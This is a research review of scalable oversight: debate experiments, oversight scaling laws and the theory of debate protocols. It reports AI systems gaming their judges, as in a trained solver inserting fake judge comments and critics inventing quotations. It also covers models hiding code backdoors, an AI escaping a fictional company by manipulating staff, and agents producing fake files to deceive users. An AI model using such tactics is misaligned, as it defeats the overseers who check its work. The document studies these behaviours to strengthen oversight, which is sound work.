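Carro and colleagues used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. In the true version, the government banned the flights and so held back an existing market. In the false one, it funded exploratory research and then decided that the flights weren't viable.

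Participants first stated a general belief, in this case whether anyone had built a working supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, read a debate of three short rounds and chose again. The study had 507 participants across five conditions. Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 in the consultancy condition, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

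The 41.3% is below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because Carro and colleagues aimed for about as many participants with a wrong general belief as with a right one, and randomly removed responses from the larger group where necessary. They also wrote each false statement to fit the wrong general belief, so people who held that belief tended to believe the statement.

| Accuracy in the debate condition (%) | Before | After |
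|---|---|---|
| Right general belief (47 people) | 61.7 | 70.2 |
| Wrong general belief (45 people) | 20.0 | 44.4 |
| Everyone | 41.3 | 57.6 |

The headline gain is an average of the gains in these two groups. If g is the share of judges with the right general belief, then:

Gain = 8.5g + 24.4(1 − g)

The reported gain of 16 points comes from a group of judges split almost evenly between right and wrong initial beliefs. If nine in ten had started with the right belief, the same debates would have raised accuracy by 10 points, to about 68%. Both figures are equally correct, but the published one describes a deliberately balanced group, not the public. The COVID-19 results depend much less on the mix, because sceptics and mainstream judges began with similar accuracy and gained about the same amount.

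A low starting point also makes improvement easier. If the people with the wrong belief had ignored the debate and guessed their second answers, their accuracy would have risen from 20% to about 50%. Guessing would have lowered the other group's accuracy, but that group improved, which counts in favour of debate, although neither group's change is significant by itself. The consultancy group started at 51.3%, so it had less to gain from guessing. After the sessions, accuracy in the two conditions was 57.6% and 48.8%, but the groups were too small to establish that the difference is real.

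In the debate condition, 19 of the 54 people who began with a wrong answer switched to the right one, and only four of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. With a single consultant, 16 of 39 people switched to the right answer and 18 of 41 abandoned it. Consultancy was therefore at least as good as debate at correcting people, but it misled them about four times as often. Much of this difference follows from making the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time, but it still suggests that the opponent in a debate helped mainly by protecting people who were already right. Consultancy also raised average confidence by 16 points without improving overall accuracy, while debate raised confidence by 10.

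Carro and colleagues got the highest accuracy by combining people's votes and weighting each vote by the person's confidence. They took 216 people who had read debates in three of the conditions and sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three. With weighted votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). With a simple majority vote, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

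These figures also depend on how the groups were balanced. In half of the groups, most members had the right general belief, and accuracy rose from 72.2% to 86.1%. In the other half, it rose from 19.4% to 44.4%, so a vote after the debate was still wrong more often than right. Voting can't remove a systematic error, such as a wrong belief that most of the group shares. Discussing the debate in small groups didn't improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62%, while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

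The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist checked them. Participants had the simple task of choosing between two short factual claims. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that human judges' cognitive biases can undermine debate, so having an opponent does not make up for every weakness in a judge.

### When AI judges benefit

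AI judges had mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew most of these facts already.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions that predict when an AI judge will benefit from debate. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. Another, the critic, decided for itself whether to agree and gave its reasons. A weaker model read the problem, the solution and the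 arguments, then judged whether the solution was correct.

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone (%) | Judge solves alone (%) | Gain from debate (points) |
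|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 | 65.2 | 7.3 to 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gain for the first Qwen pairing is given as a range because it depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. The capability gap, measured by what each model could solve alone, doesn't explain which pairings benefited. The two pairings with the largest gaps both had large gains, but the first two pairings have almost the same gap and only one of them benefited.

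Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that do fit the results. One is that the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is without seeing any arguments, because otherwise the critic has nothing to add. Every model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this did not make a critic useful if the judge could check them equally well.

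The judge also has to test the critic's claims. If the critic argues that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through that input or merely note that the critic disagrees. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the correctly judged debates that the researchers reviewed. With gpt-oss as the judge, the rate fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate, where it seems to have summarised the critic's claims instead of checking them.

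Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. Five pairings is also a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues present the rule as a hypothesis.

Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer incorrect solutions. In the successful pairings, the share of incorrect solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before. Adding a second consultant didn't produce the same gain on the programming problems, so the critic's benefit wasn't just due to the judge having more text to read.

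The critic's opening statement was enough to produce nearly all of this. Judges who read only that statement reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues also found that three rounds were no better than one. For a verdict on a single answer, one independent critique may do as well as a full debate and takes less computation. Debate then looks much like the critiques that OpenAI showed its human raters, except that the critic must also know more than the judge.

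### Letting the debaters agree

A debater with a wrong answer must keep defending it even if the opponent's argument is convincing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this rule. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. This continues for up to five rounds, and a weaker model gives the final verdict.

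The test used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had initially disagreed and one was right, so choosing at random between their answers would average 50% accuracy. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, averaged 19.6% alone, 49.2% after a debate (about what random choice would give), 57.0% after double consultancy and 62.1% after disagreement resolution.

This is a clear advantage over debate, but the better of the two models averaged 64.6% by itself. Anyone who knew which model was better could have beaten every method that involved a judge by taking that model's answers.

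The judge also had very little to do, because the models agreed on an answer in at least 96% of cases and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers. The 62.1% therefore measures how well two strong models settle their differences, and is little evidence of how well a weak judge supervises them. On the hardest questions, one pair often settled on the wrong answer. Judges scored about 38% after those discussions, compared with about 57% when they read the two models' separate arguments.

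In the one pairing where Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different strengths, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones. Handing over a decision does little harm if the judge would have made it badly, but it keeps a stronger judge from using its own judgement.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest and follow instructions, but debate is largely meant for overseers who may be unable to assume this. Two models with the same false belief, or the same reason to deceive, could agree immediately and leave the judge with no dispute to examine.

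### Gaps in information and gaps in ability

A judge can know less than the debaters or be less able, and a growing gap has different effects in each case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that hiding information from a judge does not impair the judge's reasoning. Michael's judges could understand any sentence of the story once a debater had quoted it, and the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the text. A story ten times as long would have widened the gap without making the decisive sentence harder to understand. Debate should therefore work well even when the judge has much less information, as long as the judge can trust the quotations.

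Carro's participants also mainly lacked information, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew, rather than the ability to understand it. But they weren't allowed to look anything up, and both debaters could state their versions with equal confidence. This may be one reason the participants reached only 57.6%, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

A gap in ability between critic and judge affects Elasky's two conditions in opposite ways. A stronger critic is more likely to know something the judge doesn't, but its objections may also be harder for the judge to check. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate works best when the gap is neither very small nor very large. The evidence for this is thin, because they did not vary the gap and because a very weak model may be a poor substitute for a person. Small models may fail to follow an argument that most adults would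 understand.

Elasky's puzzle results suggest that the gap in ability between debaters and judge matters less than how hard an objection is to check. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it could test a proposed rule against the example grids once the critic had shown it where to look. In such tasks, the judge could still check objections from far stronger debaters. When checking an objection requires expert judgement, the judge has to decide whom to believe, and the result depends on whether the truth is more persuasive than a falsehood.

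*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that true claims had less of an advantage over false ones when models argued for them than when people did, and suggests that the advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive. In a debate, at least, the model defending the true claim is as skilled as its opponent. But if the patient's two models end up disagreeing about how a drug affects the kidneys, and she can't check either account, their equal skill leaves her with little better than a guess.

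## Wider capability gaps and training on the judge's verdicts

Most of the debate experiments used a few fixed models that did not learn from the verdicts. Judging would be harder in real oversight. Each generation of models may pull further ahead of the people or models that judge it. Developers would also train each model on the judge's verdicts, so it could get better at winning approval without getting better at the task.

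### Oversight as a game between unequal players

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measures the effect of a wider capability gap by treating oversight as a game. The overseen model tries to do something it shouldn't, and the overseer tries to stop it. Language models of varying ability played both roles against each other, and each model received two Elo ratings per game, one for each role.

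Elo ratings come from chess, and only the difference between two players matters. If the overseen model is d points ahead, then:

Pr(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

The overseer has an even chance when the two ratings are equal. Its chance falls to 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, when the overseen model leads by 400 points, and to about 1% at 800 points.

These ratings describe skill at one game. For general capability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. They expected skill at a game to depend on general capability in three phases. A model that is too weak to play stays on a low plateau. Past some threshold g₁, its skill rises in a straight line with its general rating g:

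Game rating = starting level + α(g − g₁)

Eventually the model plays as well as the game allows, so extra capability no longer helps. All three phases appeared in a simple counting game, in which players take turns saying one to four numbers and whoever says "21" wins. The strongest models had found the winning strategy, so they could not improve further.

The slope α determines how much a lead in general capability helps in the game. If both roles gain half a point in the game for every point of general capability, and neither role is otherwise easier, a model 400 points ahead of its overseer in general capability leads by only 200 in the game. The overseer then wins 24% of the time, instead of the 9% it would win if the full 400-point gap applied.

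Engels and colleagues studied four games that resemble oversight more closely. In debate, the judge oversees the debaters. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly killing them. In the backdoor game, a model hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and the overseer has to notice it. In the wargame, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a second model guards it, and a third narrates the story and decides who won.

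### Supervising in stages

One response to a large gap is to cross it in smaller steps. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage:

Pr(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a model is 400 points ahead of its overseer, in a game where both roles gain one point per point of general capability. If the game is fair between equally capable players, direct supervision succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two stages of 200 points lowers this to 6%, because each stage succeeds only 24% of the time and both must succeed. If the overseer's role is instead easier by 400 points, direct supervision succeeds 50% of the time. Two stages raise this to 58%, with each succeeding 76% of the time, but three stages give only 56%. With these slopes,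 stages help only when the game favours the overseer, and even then each extra stage adds another chance to fail.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines for their four games to estimate the overseer's chance with the best number of stages.

| Game | What happens as models become more capable | Success at a 400-point general gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7 |
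| Mafia | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5 |
| Code backdoors | Attackers improve much faster than overseers | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Overseers improve, escaping AIs hardly change | 9.4 |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half of the time. In the other three games, a player who acts at random almost never wins, so their lower figures may reflect more skill, even though they make debate look much safer.

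The figures are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, and the estimates assume that the straight lines continue beyond that range without reaching a plateau. A shorter account of the work, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, puts the success rate close to zero at a gap of around 1,000 points.

The calculation also assumes that a model that loses to its overseer can be trusted to supervise the next one. Catching a model's backdoor doesn't make the model honest. A developer would have to retrain it and then establish that the retraining had worked, which is the original problem again. Engels and colleagues also note that the stages may not be independent. If one supervisor misses a kind of deception, its successor may miss it too.

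### What games between models can say about people

Nobody can place a human overseer on this scale, because Chatbot Arena rates models and a single number wouldn't show how uneven human ability is. A person may be slow at reading thousands of lines of code but quick to notice that someone's story has changed. The success rates therefore don't show how far ahead of people a model could get before human oversight failed.

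The slopes are more useful for judging human oversight. People do not become more capable with each model release, so what matters is whether stronger models get better at the overseen side's role. They hardly improved in debate and wargames, which suggests that a fixed overseer would lose little as its opponents improved. They did improve in Mafia and the backdoor game. The backdoor result is still slightly reassuring, because stronger models improved by writing more backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models.

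*FormalJudge* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It used four sizes of the same model family both as judges and as agents that sometimes deceived their users. The judges were less accurate when the agents were larger, and the smallest judges did worst. Larger agents produced more convincing fake files and more coherent false reasoning. Whether a wider capability gap hurts oversight therefore seems to depend on the kind of deception, and a result from one game may not carry over to another.

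The games may be too easy or too hard for people. Engels and colleagues say that the backdoors were often obvious to humans, so human reviewers might have done better than the AI overseers. In the wargame, success depended on the narrating model's judgment of what was plausible. That model put a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma in 12% of the stories as someone for the AI to manipulate. The overseen models were also prompted to misbehave, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might be much better at deception.

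### How training finds the judge's mistakes

Suppose a developer trains the patient's chatbot on ratings from patients. Patients can tell when an answer contradicts itself, but usually not when it overlooks an interaction between two drugs. Training on their ratings makes the wrong answers they recognise less common, but it makes the answers they like more common, whether right or wrong. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

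Training a model on a judge's verdicts can make those verdicts less accurate even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 63 right answers and 3 wrong ones, so 90% of its verdicts are correct. Training then changes the wrong answers until the judge accepts 60% of them. The judge now accepts 81 answers instead of 66, although the model still gets only 70 right, and the judge's accuracy falls to 75%. Anyone who had tested the judge only before training would still expect 90%.

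Earlier research found that training on human ratings can teach models to mislead the people who rate them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same effect in a small Qwen model that judged its own answers to school maths problems. Zhou stopped the model from reasoning before it answered, so it was usually wrong. Rewarding the answers it approved raised its approval rate from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The inflated approval disappeared when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead.

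The new mistakes also fooled judges that were not used in the training. Models from the Llama and Gemma families and a larger Qwen model all accepted more of the wrong answers than before. A panel of three models that approved an answer only when all three agreed still approved 55% of the wrong ones.

Zhou's result comes from an extreme case. The judge's approval rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is nearly always right can gain little by exploiting its judge. When Zhou let the model reason, it got about 84% of a related set of problems right, and the approval rate exceeded accuracy by less than nine points after training.

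When the judge had to commit to its own answer before ruling on the model's, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers instead of 71.9%. But this judge could solve most of the problems. A judge much weaker than the model would often commit to a wrong answer and then reject right answers it could not have found itself.

### Errors that spread and errors that stay put

A model learns more from some of its judge's mistakes than from others. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The models got one point for an accepted answer, nothing for a rejected one, and half a point for "I don't know". When a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the model memorised it for that question, and almost nothing carried over to new questions.

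Judges' systematic errors did carry over to the model. One judge, which Yue and Vance had set to be strict, tended to reject answers about the capitals of former states. The model answered twelve such questions correctly among the 750 used for training, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the other former-state capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire, but it still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so training had not removed the knowledge.

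The loss did not show up in the model's overall accuracy or refusal rate. A majority vote of five judges caused similar damage because the judges shared the doubt.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether the capability gap or the judge's own quality has more effect on how badly the judge is exploited, using two very small models and eight judges on school maths. Judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones before training ended up less badly fooled. The best judge accepted roughly one in five wrong answers before training and about half afterwards, while a weaker judge from the same family went from about half to nearly all. One wrong answer that the best judge accepted had every step right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

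In the two comparisons that Wang had planned, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner, the opposite of what would be expected from the capability gap. But twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. In all but one, the judge was at least as large as the model, so the study provides very little evidence about judges that are much less capable than the model.

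### Training with an opponent

Debate could help here because the opponent can learn to expose new ways of fooling the judge as the model finds them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is awarded. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human raters in RLHF.

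The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths problems. Its judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not updated during training. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

In the baseline, the judge read a solution without seeing the reference answer and voted eight times on whether the final result was correct. The share of favourable votes was the model's reward. In the debate version, a second copy of the model wrote a short critique before the vote, and its reward was 1 minus the solver's. A third version rewarded the model according to the reference answer, to show roughly what training could achieve with perfect verdicts.

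At their best, the baseline reached 72.6% accuracy, debate 74.7% and training on the answer key 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues summarise this as the performance gap recovered:

Performance gap recovered = (debate − baseline) / (answer key − baseline)

This comes to 2.1/4.7, or about 45%. A method that did no better than the baseline would score 0%, and one that matched the answer key would score 100%. The percentage is imprecise because both differences are small and the researchers ran the answer-key version only once. If that run had scored a point lower or higher, debate would have recovered 57% or 37% of the gap, respectively.

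After the peak, the baseline's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, whereas debate roughly held its best accuracy. This stability matters more than two extra points at the peak, because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so benefits from a method that is safe to leave running. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, which may explain some of the stability, since slower learning might by itself have delayed the exploitation.

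The baseline model had found crude ways to win. It declared problems flawed and wrote fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments. The judge's own reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

### The critic exploits the judge too

Training a critic to win debates also gives it an incentive to mislead the judge. In early trials, the critic wrote increasingly long attacks and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The main results depend on limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that without some restriction like this, models trained by debate will exploit the judge by default. The drawback of the limit is that a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain.

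Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and complained about ambiguous wording. In the companion post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable as long as the solver improves, because users would only see the solver's first answer. That is a fair defence of the method as training, but it would not reassure a person who had to read the debates and decide what to believe.

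In a further experiment, the researchers gave a critic the opposite task, using the answer key to reward it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved slowly, although a similarly trained model learned to classify solutions quite well. Convincing a weak judge of the correct verdict is evidently a separate skill from knowing it.

Kenton and colleagues also widened the gap by stopping the judge from reasoning at length and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The baseline model exploited this judge faster than the normal one, and a single critique with no rebuttal protected it less well. In that setup, critics easily swayed the judge by inventing quotations from the solution. When the solver could also write a rebuttal, accuracy came close to the earlier level, so an extra round of argument can make up for some weakness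 in the judge.

### From a frozen judge to people

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough training will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the process prevents it. They expect developers to use today's models as judges for the next generation, because people can't read task records that run to millions of tokens. People would design the debate rules and audit the results. An assisted human would then check samples of the judge's work and need to notice the kind of systematic error that didn't show up in Yue and Vance's summary scores.

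The judge and the model in the maths experiment were similar systems with similar training. Kenton and colleagues caution that people overseeing a far more capable AI might fail in quite different ways. A person might dismiss a solution that impersonates the judge, yet accept a fluent explanation that another model would have checked line by line.

They also warn that tasks with value judgements or ambiguous correctness may behave differently from maths. Without an objective answer to check the arguments against, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one.

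## Whether hard judgements can be reduced to ones humans get right

The main theoretical reason to expect human oversight to keep working is that a protocol might break one hard judgement into many easy ones. For example, a patient who can't judge a chatbot's account of how a drug affects the kidneys can still judge whether a warning appears in the package leaflet. With such a protocol, a stronger model could write longer and cleverer arguments without making any single step harder to check.

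The hope that hard judgements can be reduced to easier ones comes from complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, starts from the idea that "It is easier to verify a solution than to find one". Filling in a sudoku can take an hour, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute, because the rules divide it into rows, columns and boxes that can be inspected one at a time. For a medical recommendation or a research plan, somebody first has to find parts that can be checked separately like this, and there may not be any.

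### A procedure that consults a person

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, set out a way to state the claim precisely for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. A procedure, M, breaks a hard question into smaller ones and combines the answers. Where it needs a human judgement it consults H, which Irving treats as an oracle, a box that takes a question and returns an answer:

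H: X → ΔY

X is the set of questions. ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers, which allows for a person answering the same question differently on different days. M(H) is the procedure M with the person H in it. The claim is that M(H) is safe, so H can make mistakes as long as they don't make M(H) unsafe.

M is typically a tree of questions. If the patient's question splits into two, each of those splits into two, and so on for 20 levels, the tree ends in more than a million small questions, far too many for anyone to answer. In debate, the models choose which branch to dispute at each level, and a person answers only the question at the end of that path.

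In online comments, Irving divides the safety of such a scheme into two requirements. The full computation has to be safe, including the slightly altered versions of it that training might produce, and training for debate has to produce one of those versions. If people are systematically biased, the first requirement can fail even if the second is met. A perfectly played debate would then reach the same wrong answer as a million human judgements, while using far fewer of them.

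The debate experiments so far compare only the final verdict with an answer key, so their results don't show which of the two failures occurred. Researchers could find out on a small problem by having people answer every end question, since a tree with six levels has only 64. If the full tree gives the right answer and the debate doesn't, the debate caused the error.

### Why asking again removes only some errors

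If each person independently has a 70% chance of answering a small question correctly, a majority vote of 21 people is right about 97% of the time. M can deal with this kind of noise by asking the question enough times.

Now suppose the question misleads people, so that each has a 70% chance of getting it wrong. The same vote is wrong about 97% of the time, and more votes raise M's confidence in the wrong answer. This happened in Carro's voting groups when most members shared a false belief. To avoid a systematic error, M has to ask a different question. For example, people might wrongly assume that a painkiller sold without a prescription is safe with any other medicine, yet correctly report what the leaflet lists under "interactions".

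M would need to know which questions to avoid, and usually nobody does. Irving therefore proposes an assumption, G, that limits how many errors there are without saying where:

H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ

In his modified debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may also choose a rule that picks out up to a fraction ε of possible questions, and he can replace the person's answer to any of these that come up in the debate with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any such set of questions.

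Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can rewrite ten answers. One rewrite is enough to break an argument from Alice that has twelve steps which all have to hold. But if she has eleven separate arguments, each sufficient by itself and with no question in common, at least one survives. The rule protects the judge by requiring redundancy, so it also rejects true claims that rest on a single line of reasoning, as many mathematical proofs do.

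Bob's rule would be too large to write down in practice. Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, who decides for each question whether to reject the human answer and forgets it afterwards. Sampling questions from μ would show whether Cliff rejects too many human answers. But Cliff has to work out a great deal before he knows which parts of the tree the debate will reach.

### Which questions people get wrong

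How often people judge wrongly depends on which questions they are asked. They might be right on 99% of the questions they normally meet, but still misjudge every debate if trained debaters steer each dispute to the remaining 1%. Training on the judge's verdicts could push the debaters towards such questions.

Developers can avoid this problem by running the debaters, collecting the questions the debates reach, and measuring errors on those. But the assumption is then much harder to believe, because an opponent had reason to choose those questions.

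Using everyday questions has a different drawback, which a commenter on Irving's post illustrates with computer programs. Suppose the oracle can be asked whether any given program eventually stops, and the debate is about one particular program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny share of the answers about all programs, so Bob can rewrite every one of them. Alice then loses even when she is right, unless she can prove her case without the oracle. Much the same could happen in the patient's case. The questions relevant to her two drugs are a negligible share of the questions people ask, so a small ε would let Bob rewrite the answers to all of them.

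The commenter also asks how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. One reply is to check a sample more carefully, for instance by giving a team of specialists more time, and see how often they overturn the ordinary judgement. If they overturned none of 300 randomly drawn judgements, the overturn rate would be below 1% with about 95% confidence. Researchers could run this experiment today if they knew which distribution to draw from, but it would miss any mistakes that the specialists also make.

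The other reply is to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it a little. That sets ε by what keeps the protocol useful, which may have nothing to do with how often people are wrong. Irving's own example of a likely error is that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, which is worrying because many organisations plan to use scalable oversight on safety research done by AI. An evaluation panel drawn from the same field could easily share that optimism.

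### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can fail even when the judge answers every small question correctly, because the debaters don't know which step the judge should check. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion and many steps, at least one of them wrong, but neither debater can find the wrong step.

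For example, both models can use a quick test to learn that a number with hundreds of digits has a divisor other than 1 and itself, though finding the divisor may be far too hard for them. Alice claims that the number has no such divisor. She splits the range of possible divisors in half and asserts that neither half contains one. Bob knows that one half must, but he can only guess which. Alice then splits the half he picked. After 20 rounds, the chance that Bob's range still contains a divisor is about one in a million. The judge eventually checks a small range, finds no divisor and sides with Alice.

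This weakens the claim that a lie is easier to refute than to tell, because Bob loses even though he knows he is right. The judge could reject any long argument unless someone has checked every step, but honest arguments about difficult subjects are often long too.

We know little from experiments about how common such arguments are. Irving thinks studies since the original work have been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem, and he wants datasets built to provoke it. Debates about short stories are poorly suited to this because a single quotation often settles them. A better test would use questions on which the honest debater can show that the conclusion is false but can't locate the error, and measure how often the judge believes the other side.

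### Estimating instead of pointing

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then chooses one of these claims and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that claim.

Suppose Alice divides the range of possible divisors into 100 parts and claims that none contains a divisor. Bob has no idea where the divisor is, so he gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. Treated as independent, these estimates give only about a 37% chance that all 100 claims hold, so her argument no longer establishes its conclusion. To beat Bob, she would have to point to a part for which 99% is clearly wrong, but she can't because she doesn't know where the divisor is either.

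The same reply works against an honest Alice. If all of her 100 steps are true, Bob can still say 99% for each, and she can object only that he should have said 100%. The protocol therefore requires Alice to have an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences, a property called stability. A diagnosis supported by 100 signs is stable if any 60 of them would be enough, but a proof that needs all 100 of its steps is not.

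Irving also requires that Alice know how to answer the claims correctly herself. Without this condition, one could re-encode a problem mathematically so that it always formally had plenty of independent evidence, even if no debater could work out what the evidence showed.

Debate also requires the debaters to have similar abilities and to be able to draw on the same rules of thumb. If Bob can read Alice's reasoning or context and thinks much as she does, she shouldn't be able to hide anything from him. Irving expects this to fail if Alice is a stronger model or a very different one.

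The similarity condition compares the debaters with each other, not with the judge, so two copies of a model meet it however far the model is ahead of people. This is the theory's best reason to expect oversight to keep working as the capability gap grows. But training may make the copies less similar. Kenton and colleagues rewarded the solver and the critic for opposite results, and copies trained that way could learn different tricks. Researchers can test this by checking whether each copy still predicts the other's answers after training.

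Stability is harder to establish. Researchers could test it by slightly changing the estimates in arguments that models give on real tasks and checking whether the conclusions change. The results would cover only the tasks sampled. If the important claims in safety research depend on long chains of reasoning with no independent support, the protocol could not confirm them.

### From a protocol to a safety case

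A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Besides debate, UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and exploration guarantees (grounds to think that training will find the behavior it is supposed to reward). Together with debate, these would give outer alignment, in which the training signal rewards what developers actually want.

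A model can receive the right rewards and still behave differently in new situations. UK AISI relies on continued training while the model is in use to address this, and claims sufficient safety only in low-stakes contexts, where no single mistake does great harm and developers can notice errors and train them away. The argument does not cover a model that behaves well for months but could do great harm with a single action.

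### A bound on accepting a false claim

Debate theory assumes that the human judgements at the ends of the tree are largely correct. In September 2026, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposed a scheme for a single model and a person who may also get the checks wrong. It adapts interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust.

The running example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. In each round she draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and his panel starts at 10:15, the check for double-booked speakers fails regardless of the model's answer. If at least one of the J requirements is broken,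 a random check exposes the problem with probability at least 1/J.

Let q be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest chance that the person performs it correctly. The chance that a false claim passes the check as a person really carries it out is then at most:

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by q̄ after each pass. A single failure sets the score to zero and ends the review with a rejection. She accepts the claim if the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she is willing to take of accepting a false claim. A false claim passes each check with a probability of at most q̄, so its score doesn't grow on average. Since the score starts at 1 and can't go below zero, its probability of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, for example, a false claim's score reaches 20 at most one time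 in 20. This limit holds however cleverly the model adapts its answers.

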